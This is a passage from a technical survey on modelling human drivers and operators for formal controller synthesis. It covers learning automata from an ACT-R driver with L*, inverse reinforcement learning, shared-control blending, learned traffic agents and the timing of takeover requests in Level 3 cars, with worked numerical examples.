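Eiras had to choose by hand which parts of the driver to keep. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) instead used L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, to find a small model by running the ACT-R driver on chosen inputs. The resulting model is a finite automaton, a set of states in which each input produces an output and leads to a next state.

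A toy driver shows how L* works. Each second, the car either sounds a warning or stays quiet, and the driver either brakes or carries on. The driver brakes at the first two warnings in a row but ignores any that follow, until a quiet second resets the count. L* is not given this rule, but it can restart the driver and try any sequence of inputs.

L* first records what the driver does after a single input, either from the start or after one earlier input. In every case, the driver brakes at a warning and carries on when the car gives no warning. Since the earlier input seems to make no difference, L* builds a hypothesis automaton with one state, in which the driver always brakes when warned.

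It then tests this proposal on random sequences. Eventually one of them contains three warnings in a row, and the driver ignores the third. This is a counterexample, so L* adds the sequence to its table, together with its shorter beginnings. The start and the situation after one warning still look identical when L* tries one more input. But after one further warning they lead to situations that differ: in one the driver brakes at the next warning, and in the other the driver ignores it. L* therefore adds a column for two warnings in a row, which records the driver's response to the last one:

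| Inputs so far | Next: quiet | Next: warning | Next: two warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | carries on | brakes | brakes |
| One warning | carries on | brakes | carries on |
| Two warnings | carries on | carries on | carries on |

Every other sequence in the table matches one of these rows. Three warnings give the same row as two, and any sequence that ends in a quiet second gives the first row. L* now proposes an automaton with three states, one for each row, which matches the toy driver exactly.

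L* requires a check of whether its automaton is correct. In practice, nobody can provide this check for a complicated driver, so random tests replace it, and they can miss rare behaviour. If each input has an even chance of being a warning, it takes 14 inputs on average to produce three warnings in a row, and about 2.1 million to produce twenty. If a driver ignores a warning only when it is the twentieth in a row, L* would keep the one-state model until that sequence occurred, and a controller designed for that model would rely on warnings that the driver ignores.

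### Playing a game against the learned driver

Hajnorouzi and colleagues applied L* to an ACT-R model, adapted from Salvucci's, of a driver following another vehicle on a single-lane road. The inputs were four levels of time headway, and the outputs were the driver's chosen acceleration and the production rules that led to it. The learned automaton had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and input.

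They added timing by hand, based on the 50-millisecond cycle, and combined the automaton with models of both vehicles, sensor errors and a controller. The result is a timed game between the controller and a second player, made up of the driver and everything else, in which each player chooses what to do and when. UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, searches for a strategy that makes the controller win whatever the other player does. For a safety requirement, such a tool can start with the set of all safe states and repeatedly remove those from which the controller cannot guarantee staying within the set, until there are none left to remove. If the starting state remains, the controller has a winning strategy.

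The controller has three modes. In nominal mode, it accepts the driver's acceleration. In advisory mode, it gives a hint that makes the driver check the headway again. In intervention mode, it overrides the driver and brakes at 1 to 3 metres per second squared. It chooses the mode based on the time headway, with an example minimum of 1.5 seconds, and the time to collision, with an example minimum of 2 seconds. UPPAAL found a strategy that keeps the car behind the vehicle ahead until it reaches its destination.

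The proof covers fewer situations than the word "game" suggests. The learned automaton is deterministic, so it always responds in the same way to the same sequence of headways, although ACT-R includes random variation. The vehicle ahead follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The requirement compares only the positions of the two vehicles, so a gap of one metre would satisfy it. In the published simulation sample, the acceleration applied in nominal mode twice differs from the one the driver chose. This could be a delay, but it is hard to reconcile with a mode that accepts the driver's choice.

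ACT-R can behave in ways that no finite automaton reproduces exactly, so the learned driver is only an approximation. Hajnorouzi and colleagues therefore propose a refinement loop. Engineers would run the controller with the full ACT-R driver (co-simulation) and look for violations of the requirements. They would feed each violation back to L*, learn a better automaton, synthesise a new controller and repeat the process. The researchers describe the loop in detail but had not yet applied it in the case study. They also have not proved that it would end, so engineers might have to stop it once performance is good enough.

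The loop would be unnecessary if engineers could translate ACT-R into UPPAAL's language and solve the game directly. Other researchers have translated parts of ACT-R to find errors in its models, but Hajnorouzi and colleagues say current synthesis algorithms do not appear able to handle a full translation.

### A drone operator who gets tired

A human model can use psychological findings without simulating thought. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche et al., 2015) bases its model of a drone operator on general trends in human-factors research, which studies how people perform with machines. People tend to make more errors under stress and fewer when proficient. One study found that on tasks requiring long periods of attention, response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial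 value.

The drone flies itself between six points on a road network, and the operator steers its camera. If a picture is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again. The model describes the operator's accuracy with four numbers:

- the probability of a good picture under low workload, such as 0.9,
- the same probability under high workload, such as 0.8,
- the number of pictures after which the operator is tired, such as 10, and
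- the factor by which tiredness multiplies both probabilities, such as 0.7.

A more proficient operator has higher values for the first two. Workload is equally likely to be low or high, so a fresh operator succeeds with probability 0.85 and a tired one with probability 0.595. On average, the fresh operator needs 0.18 extra circles at each point and the tired one 0.68. A circle takes 10 time units, so tiredness adds about 5 units per point, while flying one stretch of road takes 60. This helps explain why fatigue affected the results less than the operator's choice of route.

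The operator chooses the next road at three of the points. In the first version of the model, these choices have fixed probabilities, so only the drone's choices are left open, and the whole model is an MDP with about 60,000 states. Feng and colleagues used PRISM to find the best flight plans for a mission to visit three points. The drone also had to limit how often it entered restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary might detect it. The fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered these zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding them completely took at least 1,040 units. The operator can choose from a curve of plans between these extremes, along which saving time always means more zone visits.

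The best plan also depends on the operator. The most fuel-efficient plan used 8 units of fuel for an operator who always avoids restricted zones and 5 units for one who tends to choose roads through them, but the second plan crossed a zone.

Fixed probabilities are hard to justify if operators change their minds or respond to events that the model leaves out. The second version therefore lets the operator choose any road and the angle at which the drone leaves a point. The model becomes a game in which the drone's plan has to work even if the operator makes the worst choices. On some missions, an operator with complete freedom could send the drone in a loop forever. To limit this, Feng and colleagues added a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. They consider this easier to measure than a separate probability for every road.

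When the operator delegated nothing, the expected time rose to about 3,500 units, almost nine times that of the fastest plan in the MDP. The increase comes from assuming almost nothing about the operator's choices. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise that lets the operator's probabilities vary within a limited set, as in a convex MDP. A smaller set gives a better guaranteed time but covers fewer operators.

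The researchers had no data from real operators. They call their model "hypothetical" and say the experiments use "fictional numbers", chosen to match general trends in the literature. The times therefore show what the method can calculate and how the result changes with each assumption, but they do not predict how long a real mission would take.

### Comparing the theory with people

A proof about an artificial driver applies to real drivers only as far as the psychological theory behind it is accurate. Co-simulation, which runs the controller with the full ACT-R driver, can expose behaviour that L* missed, but if ACT-R itself is wrong about people, the controller can pass and still fail on the road. Hajnorouzi and colleagues also suggest comparing several cognitive architectures, since some represent aspects of the mind, such as emotion, that others leave out. Disagreement between the architectures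 would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence because they can share the same mistaken assumption.

Researchers have compared ACT-R with people in many human-factors studies, including the highway study by Salvucci and colleagues. Hajnorouzi and colleagues add that such a model can explain why a driver acts, which a formula fitted to data cannot, though it may reproduce steering and braking less precisely. But validation in ordinary highway traffic does not show that the model correctly predicts what a driver will do with half a second to avoid a crash. Nor does it automatically apply to a modified version of the driver model, let alone to a Markov chain or automaton derived from one. The main advantage of these models is that they can simulate situations nobody has driven, but nobody has checked their predictions in those situations.

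Hajnorouzi and colleagues accept that experiments with people are still necessary. Feng and colleagues propose a way to decide which experiments to run first. Engineers would solve the game, find the possible operator behaviour that limits the drone's performance most, and then collect data on how real operators behave at that point. If the data rule out the worst behaviour, the engineers can shrink the set of allowed probabilities and solve the game again.

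## Inferring people's goals and their reactions to the machine

Another way to predict what drivers will do in unrecorded situations is to infer what they want. A driver who wants to get home quickly and safely has the same aims on a new road, so a model of those aims can suggest what she will do there. Inverse reinforcement learning represents people's aims as a reward function, a formula that scores what happens, and searches for one that makes the actions they took likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for the actions that score highest under a given reward function.

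### From choices to a reward function

People do not always pick their best option, so the method needs a rule that turns rewards into probabilities. The usual one is the noisily rational choice rule:

P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(a′))

V(a) is the total reward that action a leads to, and the sum runs over all available actions. The rationality coefficient β, which is unrelated to the β of the likelihood sets, determines how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions have values 1 and 0, the person picks the better one with probability 0.95 when β is 3, 0.62 when β is 0.5, and 0.5 when β is 0.

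Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, applies this rule to whole sequences of actions, with β fixed at 1. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward function, a robot that sees a person carry out the sequence u updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) P(u | θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each observation shifts belief towards the parameters that made it likely.

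Suppose, for illustration, that a driver often gets stuck behind a lorry on a two-lane road, where overtaking would save ten seconds. Staying behind has value 0, and overtaking has value

V = w₁ × seconds saved + w₂ × (1 if an oncoming vehicle is in view, otherwise 0)

The driver overtakes 88% of the time when the road ahead is empty and 12% of the time when something is coming. With β at 1, these frequencies correspond to values of 2 and −2, so w₁ is 0.2 and w₂ is −4. The model can now predict a case missing from the recordings. If overtaking a tractor would save 20 seconds and a vehicle is coming, V is 0.2 × 20 − 4 = 0, so the driver would overtake half the time. This prediction assumes, without confirmation from the recordings, that saving 20 seconds is worth exactly twice as much as saving ten.

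Fixing β does not restrict the model here because the data determine only the product of β and the rewards. Doubling both weights and halving β would give the same probabilities.

The choice of features, the quantities that have weights, matters much more. Suppose the modeller leaves out oncoming vehicles, and one was in view on half the occasions. The driver then seems to overtake at random 50% of the time, and the best fit is w₁ = 0, which would mean that the driver does not care about saving time. The model also predicts overtaking into oncoming traffic as often as on an empty road. More recordings of the same kind would only make the modeller more confident in this result.

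*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used recordings of real traffic and found that removing the feature for interaction with other vehicles made models of individual drivers less accurate. Without that feature, the error on new driving was about 2.2 metres for models fitted to individual drivers and 3.4 metres for a general model, so differences between people also matter.

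Some aims are hard to demonstrate, so in her thesis Sadigh showed people two computer-generated drives at a time and asked which they preferred. Her algorithm chooses the pair whose answer should eliminate the most remaining candidate reward functions. If every answer were reliable and halved the candidates, ten answers would leave about one in a thousand. But people can behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them. Dragan notes that they start to teach, whereas standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes they act as they would in isolation.

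### Planning around another driver's reaction

A reward function also makes it possible to predict how someone will respond to the car. If the car starts to move into the next lane, the driver there may slow down to let it in. Dragan describes this interaction as a game between two players with different rewards. The full game takes too much computation to solve and usually has several solutions, and people do not make everyday decisions by solving games.

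Even a crude approximation can help if the machine corrects it often. In one experiment that Dragan reports, 234 people recruited online shared a route-planning task with a simulated robot. The robot assumed that each person would follow the best joint plan, but people soon departed from it. When the robot recomputed the plan after every human move, the teams finished significantly faster than when it kept to the original. But a wrong prediction is harder to recover from in a car travelling at 20 metres a second than in a route-planning task.

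Other drivers do not share the car's goals, so Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave the other driver a separate reward function, learned by inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that she treats the car's plan as fixed and chooses her best response to it. The car then chooses

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

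Here x is the present situation, u_R is the car's plan, u_H*(u_R) is the driver's best response to that plan, and R_R is the car's total reward. "Argmax" means the plan that maximizes this reward. The car carries out the first action of the plan, observes what happens and plans again. To do this in near real time, its software calculates how a small change in the plan would change the driver's response.

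A simplified merge shows how this changes the car's behaviour. The rewards are invented.

| Car | Other driver | Driver's reward | Car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges ahead | Brakes | −1 | 2 |
| Merges ahead | Keeps her speed | −5 | −10 |
| Waits | Brakes | −1 | 0 |
| Waits | Keeps her speed | 0 | 0 |

A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle predicts that she will keep her speed, so it waits, while one that models her best response predicts that she will brake, so it merges. Under the noisily rational rule with β at 1, she brakes with probability 0.98, and merging is worth 1.78 on average. Merging stops being worthwhile when β falls below 0.40. If the −10 payoff stood for a crash and were −1,000 instead, the car should wait unless β exceeded 1.55. Planning with the best response alone doesn't reveal these thresholds, because it leaves out the drivers who fail to brake.

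In simulation, Sadigh and colleagues' car merged in front of people to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to make someone move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to let another driver go first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation; nobody had programmed them. Dragan reports that, in a user study with a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated people as obstacles. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the resulting behaviour as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. The study supports the claim that people tended to react as the car's plan required, but a higher average reward does not show how often they failed to, and a safety requirement depends on those cases.

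An inattentive driver is the exception, and the car cannot observe attention directly. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the car probe the driver, for example by inching forward at a junction. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues defines the reward for probing as the expected fall in the car's uncertainty plus a weighted reward for reaching its goal. Suppose the car's model gives equal odds that a driver is attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car edges towards her lane, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. Observing her reaction then removes 0.4 bits of uncertainty on average. Keeping to its own lane would not reduce the uncertainty if both kinds of driver would carry on as before.

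In simulation and with real users, probing identified drivers' characteristics significantly better than passive observation. But a probe is most useful when the driver may be distracted, which is also when it is most dangerous. The safety requirement has to limit probing separately, because a large enough weight on information could outweigh the risk. Sadigh's thesis also uses a falsifier, confined to a learned bound on the model's error, to test how wrong the learned reward function can be before the system becomes unsafe.

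People's reactions also complicate the division between the system S and its environment E, because the human model needs the car's plan as an input. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds such a model in two layers. Given the car's plan, it predicts how likely a human driver is to make each discrete decision, such as to yield or go first, and then the range of paths that would follow from each. Separating the decisions avoids averaging their outcomes, which can be dangerous. If the driver will end up either ten metres ahead of the car or ten metres behind it, the mean prediction wrongly puts her alongside it. A software update that changes how the car merges can also change how people respond, so engineers cannot assume that a human model validated with one controller will fit the next.

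### Updating confidence in the model

A driver may also behave in ways that none of the reward functions on the car's list explain. The car can detect this by treating β as unknown. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) keeps a probability for every possible combination of goal and β, and updates them all with each new observation. A low β can mean that the person is behaving erratically or that the model of the person is poor, and the predictions spread out in either case.

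Suppose there is one goal, β is either 3 or 0.5 with equal probability, and each second the person chooses between the two actions with values 1 and 0:

| Observed so far | Probability that β is 3 | Chance of the worse action next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Better action once | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Worse action once | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Worse action twice | 0.02 | 0.37 |

One unexpected action reduces confidence far more than one expected action restores it. If the person chooses the worse action once, they have to choose the better one five times before β is again more likely to be 3.

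This caution wears off when someone has behaved predictably for a long time. After twenty better actions, it takes five worse ones in a row before the low β becomes more likely, which is too slow if the driver has just fallen asleep. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) identifies this trouble with "forgetting" as a general weakness of methods that update an old estimate. The 2026 paper addresses it by letting β and the goal change over time. If β has a 5% chance of switching between its two values each second, the probability that it is 3 never settles above 0.87, and one worse action brings it below one half.

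A car can use these predictions to avoid everywhere the person might reach, ignoring only a small share of the probability. If it may ignore 5%, it can disregard the worse action when β is 3 but must allow for both actions when β is 0.5. If the person's behaviour matches the predicted probabilities and the car stays out of the predicted region, the chance of a collision in each step is at most the share it ignored. These shares add up, so to keep the total below 1% over ten seconds, the car can ignore only 0.1% each second.

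Lowering β cannot correct every error. The model never gives the worse of two actions a probability above 0.5, so if someone prefers that action for a reason missing from the model, it underestimates how likely they are to choose it. For example, if a driver is heading for a side street that is not among the listed goals, her steering looks irrational and β falls. The prediction then spreads over the whole road instead of concentrating on the turn she is about to make. Even at β = 0, the model describes random behaviour rather than the worst case, so only a reachable set covers a driver who steers towards the car on purpose.

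### Changing an operator's commands as little as possible

When a person and a machine control the same vehicle, the automation can correct the person's commands as well as predict them. People generally want to keep as much control as they can, so the correction should be small. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, turned this into a synthesis problem:

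1. People steer a simulated vehicle, and inverse reinforcement learning converts each person's commands into a strategy that gives the probability of every command in every state.
2. That strategy turns the vehicle's MDP into a Markov chain, and a model checker calculates the probability of meeting the specification.
3. If this probability is too low, an algorithm looks for a strategy that meets the specification while changing the person's probabilities as little as possible.
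4. The automation supplies commands that, blended with the person's, produce the corrected strategy.

The blend is a weighted average. In each state, the probability of a command is b times the person's probability plus (1 − b) times the automation's, where b is the weight given to the person.

Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with two consecutive decisions. A risky command leads towards the bad outcome with probability 0.6 and a careful one with probability 0.4. The bad outcome happens only if both decisions go wrong. Someone who chooses at random has a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the specified limit is 0.21. Reducing the probability of the risky command from 0.5 to 0.29 brings the risk just under the limit. If the person has half the weight, the automation must choose the risky command with probability 0.08 to achieve this. If the person's weight is above 0.58, no automation can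 meet the specification, because even one that is always careful leaves the risky command too likely.

In the main experiment, five people steered a wheelchair across an eight-by-eight grid to an exit while a robotic vacuum cleaner moved around the room. The specification required a probability of at least 0.7 of reaching the exit without a crash. The strategy learned from one participant achieved 0.546, and the blended strategy achieved 0.747. Blending changed the probability of any command by at most 0.27. When the researchers simulated the blended strategy, the wheelchair avoided a crash in roughly 70% of runs, as predicted.

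The 2016 algorithm corrected the strategy greedily and could change it more than necessary. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, found the smallest possible change by repeated halving. Their algorithm first checks whether any strategy within 0.5 of the person's meets the specification. If so, it tries 0.25, and if not, 0.75. Each check is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently, and ten checks find the smallest change to within a thousandth. On a grid the same size as in 2016, the largest change fell from about 0.15 with the greedy method to 0.03.

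Their second case was a drone whose operator had to visit three regions in turn while avoiding enemy aircraft and restricted zones. One operator's learned strategy violated the specification with probability 0.496, when the limit was 0.3. To correct this, the greedy method changed the strategy by up to 0.418, and the new method by at most 0.038. Such a small change can be enough because it applies at every step. For example, if a mission has 20 equally risky steps, cutting the risk at each from 0.034 to 0.018 reduces the total risk from about 0.5 to 0.3.

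The correction becomes much larger when the mission also has a time limit:

| Required probability of success | Limit on expected time | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 0.054 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.380 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.598 |

With a change of 0.598, the automation is in some states practically replacing the operator's choice, though it remains the smallest correction that works.

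The proof depends on the learned strategy. Cubuktepe and colleagues use Hoeffding's bound to calculate that 1,060 samples are enough to estimate a person's probability of success within 0.05 at 99% confidence, and they count each command as a sample. But a person succeeds or fails over a whole run, and crossing the grid from corner to corner takes at least 14 commands. If only whole runs are independent, 1,060 commands give at most 75 samples, and the same bound only guarantees an estimate within 0.19.

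Cubuktepe and colleagues also altered the drone operator's strategy by up to 0.5 and found that the size of the correction it needed hardly changed. However, they computed a new correction for each altered operator, so the result shows that the method works for different people, but not that a correction designed for one person is safe for another.

They also acknowledge assuming that the operator does not adapt to the assistance. In the two-decision example, the person might notice that the automation prevents most mistakes and begin to choose the risky command every time. With equal weights and the automation unchanged, the blended probability of that command would rise to 0.54 and the risk to 0.26. That risk exceeds the limit of 0.21 and is slightly higher than the original risk without assistance. An operator could change in this way within an afternoon.

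### Traffic agents learned from recordings

To test a car in simulation, engineers need many simulated road users who react to it and to each other. Brown and colleagues, who reviewed 200 driver models, distinguish this kind of traffic simulation from motion prediction. Prediction runs while the car drives and forecasts how the current situation will develop, whereas traffic simulation runs offline and explores a wide range of situations, often to find weaknesses in the car's software.

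The simplest simulation replays recorded traffic around the car, but replayed vehicles cannot react. If the test car brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind drives into it. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes similarly that real drivers can adapt to manoeuvres that replayed traffic does not allow for.

Learned traffic agents are neural networks that control simulated road users. In the basic form of training, a network receives a map and the recent positions of everyone in a scene, and outputs a probability for each possible next move. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded moves as likely as possible. This method needs no reward function or hand-chosen features, but it also gives engineers no stated goals to inspect.

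A network can predict single moves well and still produce unrealistic traffic, because in simulation each move becomes part of the input for the next. If 99% of its moves are plausible and it makes ten a second, only 45% of eight-second simulations contain no implausible move. After one mistake, the vehicle may be in a position that no recorded driver was in, which makes another mistake more likely. Developers therefore also train the network on its own simulated drives and reward it for staying close to what real drivers did.

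Realism scores compare simulated traffic with recordings. A typical benchmark gives the agents the start of a recorded scene and runs the simulation many times. It then uses the simulated continuations to estimate how probable the real one was, based on measures such as speed, distance to other vehicles and position on the road. The final score averages these estimates over many road users and scenes.

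Such an average can favour the wrong model for safety testing. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 contains a driver who runs a red light, and that each scene is scored from 0 to 1. The first model never produces such a driver. It scores 0.80 on ordinary scenes and 0 on the rare ones, an average of 0.799. The second model produces these drivers at the right rate and scores 0.80 on the rare scenes, but only 0.79 on ordinary ones, an average of 0.790. The second model ranks lower, although only it can be used to test whether the car copes with a driver who runs a red light. Importance sampling cannot fix the first model, because that model never produces the event.

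Recordings made from outside a vehicle show where it went, but they also leave out whether its driver was looking at a phone. An agent trained on these recordings can reproduce the swerves of distracted drivers only as unexplained variation. Engineers cannot specify a distracted driver in a particular scene unless they add distraction to the model and find data for it.

A benchmark could score rare behaviour separately, but it would need enough examples. If drivers do something dangerous in one encounter out of 10,000, recording it at least once with 95% probability takes about 30,000 independent encounters, by the rule of three. Each kind of dangerous behaviour needs its own examples, and a score for how drivers respond to an automated car needs encounters with such a car.

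## Timing the handover of control to a person

A Level 3 car hands the whole driving task to the driver rather than blending the driver's commands with its own, so its designer has to decide when the car should call the driver. If the call comes too late, the driver has no time to act, and if calls come too often, the driver gains little from the automation. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) treats this choice as a controller synthesis problem.

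### Four criteria for calling the driver

In the system, an automatic controller and a person can each drive the car, and an advisory controller decides when the person is needed, which it communicates through a single signal, *auto*. While *auto* is true, the automatic controller may drive, and when it turns false, the person should take over. The person can also take control unprompted, for example by pressing a pedal, and her commands then replace those of the automation.

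The person's response time is a whole number T, counted in steps of the model. Li and colleagues derived four criteria from the American road safety regulator's 2013 description of cars that drive themselves but expect the driver to be available:

- Monitoring: the advisory controller bases its decision on what has happened so far, not on predictions.
- Minimally intervening: it calls the person as little as possible, according to a cost that reflects how likely the environment is to force a failure and how much driving the person has to do.
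- Prescient: *auto* turns false at least T steps before any unsafe state.
- Conditionally correct: the automatic controller avoids unsafe states while *auto* is true, and for T − 1 steps after it turns false.

### When another car blocks the view

In the paper's main example, an automated car, A, has to follow another car, B, along a two-lane road. The road consists of numbered squares, with odd numbers in one lane and even numbers in the other. Car A can see two squares ahead unless another vehicle is in the way. In each step, A and a third car, C, can move up to two squares forward, and B can move one.

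The specification requires that if A can see B now, A can still see B after the next step. It also forbids two cars from occupying the same square or passing through each other when they change lanes side by side.

No automatic controller can guarantee all of this. If B is on square 8, C on square 5 and A on square 4 or 6, car C can block both A's view and its path, so A loses sight of B in the next step whatever it does. The advisory controller has to call the driver before the cars reach this position.

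### From a counterstrategy to a warning

A specification is realisable if some controller can meet it whatever the environment does. If it is not, the environment has a counterstrategy, a rule for choosing its moves that forces a violation against every controller. The algorithm uses this counterstrategy to decide when to call:

1. It draws the counterstrategy as a graph. Each node is a situation, and each arrow is a move by the environment together with the car's reply.
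2. It marks the failures. These are nodes where every reply breaks a safety rule, and loops where the environment can forever prevent something that the car must eventually do.
3. It removes every node that is fewer than T steps from a failure.
4. From the remaining arrows, it chooses the cheapest set that cuts every route towards a failure.
5. It synthesises an automatic controller on the assumption that the environment never makes the chosen moves. The advisory controller watches for those moves and turns *auto* false as soon as one occurs.

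After the third step, every remaining arrow leads to a node at least T steps from failure, so a call triggered by any of them comes early enough. The cost of an arrow is

w = pen × len / c

Here c is the number of legal moves the environment has at the arrow's starting node, len is the shortest distance from that node to a failure, and pen is a penalty the designer chooses. The formula gives a low value to an arrow that is one of many possible moves, because it seldom triggers a call. A call far from the failure gets a higher value because the person has to drive for longer.

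Suppose three nodes in a row lie three, two and one steps from a failure, the environment has four legal moves at each, and pen is 0.2. The arrow from the first node to the second has a weight of 0.15, and the arrow from the second to the third has a weight of 0.10. If T is 1, the algorithm chooses the later arrow because its weight is lower. If T is 2, the algorithm has already removed the third node, so it has to call the person one step earlier.

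In the car-following example with T = 1, the algorithm produced a rule for when car A is on square 4, B on 6 and C on 1. The car calls the driver if C moves to square 3 or 5 while B stays on 6, or if C moves to 5 while B moves to 8. It makes the call even though C may not go on to get in the way.

The result is minimally intervening only by this measure of cost. Li and colleagues assume that every legal move of the environment is equally likely, although the method also works with other probabilities. The total cost also does not account for how often the car reaches each arrow's starting node, so a very rare warning can count as much as a daily one.

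### Where the guarantee ends

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns either a fully automatic controller or one that meets the four criteria. The proof assumes that the car starts at least T steps from any failure and that the counterstrategy forces a violation as quickly as possible. If the environment could force a violation faster, the graph would not include that path, and the driver could be called too late.

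The theorem's guarantee ends after the T steps. The model allows the driver to be "any arbitrary relation" between what happens on the road and the commands the car receives, so it includes drivers who steer into car C or never wake up as well as careful ones. The theorem also doesn't cover returning control to the automation. Li and colleagues suggest that the advisory controller could keep watching the road and tell the driver when the automation can resume, but they leave this to future work.

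T has to include the time the driver needs to avoid the danger as well as the time to respond, because a driver who uses all T steps to take hold of the wheel may have none left for steering.

### Converting seconds into steps

To use the method, an engineer has to convert the takeover time from seconds into a number of steps, T. If a driver needs six seconds to take over and each step lasts half a second, T is 12, compared with 1 in the example on the numbered squares. At 30 metres a second, the car covers 180 metres before the driver takes over.

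A larger T requires sensors with a longer range and makes a larger share of the calls unnecessary. Suppose that a failure happens only if the environment makes an unfavourable move at every remaining step, and that each such move has a probability of 0.5. With T = 1, half of the situations that trigger a call would otherwise end in failure. With T = 12, only one in 4,096 would, and few drivers would keep responding promptly when almost every call is unnecessary.

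Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, or two to five steps. These figures are for people who are already driving. Someone who has been reading must first look up, work out what is happening and get ready to steer.

### Measured takeover times

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, systematically reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over control of a vehicle. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. A hand on the wheel does not count, because drivers can put it there by reflex before they understand the situation.

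An earlier meta-analysis that the review cites covered 520 cases. The mean takeover time varied from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Times were shorter in four manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers on real roads, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds and an average of 1.14 seconds. Road data have their own problems, but the difference is a reason not to assume that simulator times apply unchanged on the road.

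Takeover time also depends on the situation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues with an urgent request and no secondary task, young drivers took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. In another study, where drivers had been reading and the request was not urgent, younger drivers averaged 3.61 seconds and older ones 4.33. Age made no significant difference in the experiment by Körber and colleagues, so its effect varies. Liang and colleagues found 23 factors in the literature that influence takeover time, many of which also influence each other.

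### Why the mean is the wrong value for T

If a designer sets T to the mean takeover time, the car calls a large share of drivers too late. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. The older readers had a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed distribution, 42% would take longer than the mean.

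A guarantee needs the upper end of the distribution, which is the time by which all but an acceptably small share of drivers have taken over. The mean and standard deviation do not determine this time. For the older readers, it could be any of the following:

| Share of drivers in control | Normal distribution | Lognormal distribution | Worst case for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.4 s | 7.8 s | 12.4 s |
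| 99% | 8.6 s | 10.3 s | 22.6 s |
| 99.9% | 10.0 s | 14.0 s | 62.5 s |

The last column comes from Cantelli's inequality, under which at most 1/(1 + k²) of drivers can be k or more standard deviations above the mean. The first two columns differ only in the assumed shape of the distribution, which changes the 99.9% figure by four seconds, or 120 metres at 30 metres a second. If an experiment reports only a mean and a standard deviation, the designer has to guess the 99.9% figure, which matters most.

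Measuring the longest takeover times directly takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that at most one driver in 1,000 needs longer than the allowed time T takes about 3,000 takeovers, each by a different driver, with none late. The sample also has to match the situations in which the car will request takeovers, because a T that is long enough on an empty road may be too short in dense traffic.

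Some drivers may not respond at all. If one in 500 is asleep or has collapsed, no value of T can raise the share of drivers in control above 99.8%.

### Time budgets and buffers

The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. Subtracting the takeover time leaves a buffer in which the driver brakes or changes lanes. T in the 2014 method should therefore cover the whole budget.

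Many experiments have given drivers seven seconds to take over, while the studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. In ten of those studies, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00, which add up to a budget of 8.65 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers about 260 metres in that time, and a model with half-second steps needs 18 steps to cover it. Because this budget is based on averages, it does not guarantee slow drivers enough time.

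The budget also affects how quickly people respond. When Gold and colleagues raised it from five to seven seconds, the mean takeover time rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds. Wu and colleagues tested longer budgets too, and found mean takeover times of 2.98 seconds with a budget of seven seconds, 3.47 with eleven and 3.08 with fifteen. An engineer who lengthens the budget to suit the measured takeover times therefore has to measure them again with the new budget.

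Longer time budgets do not always help, because drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm. In their review, Liang and colleagues hypothesise that the outcome follows an inverted U, improving as the budget grows and then slowly getting worse. They have not yet fitted this curve to data.

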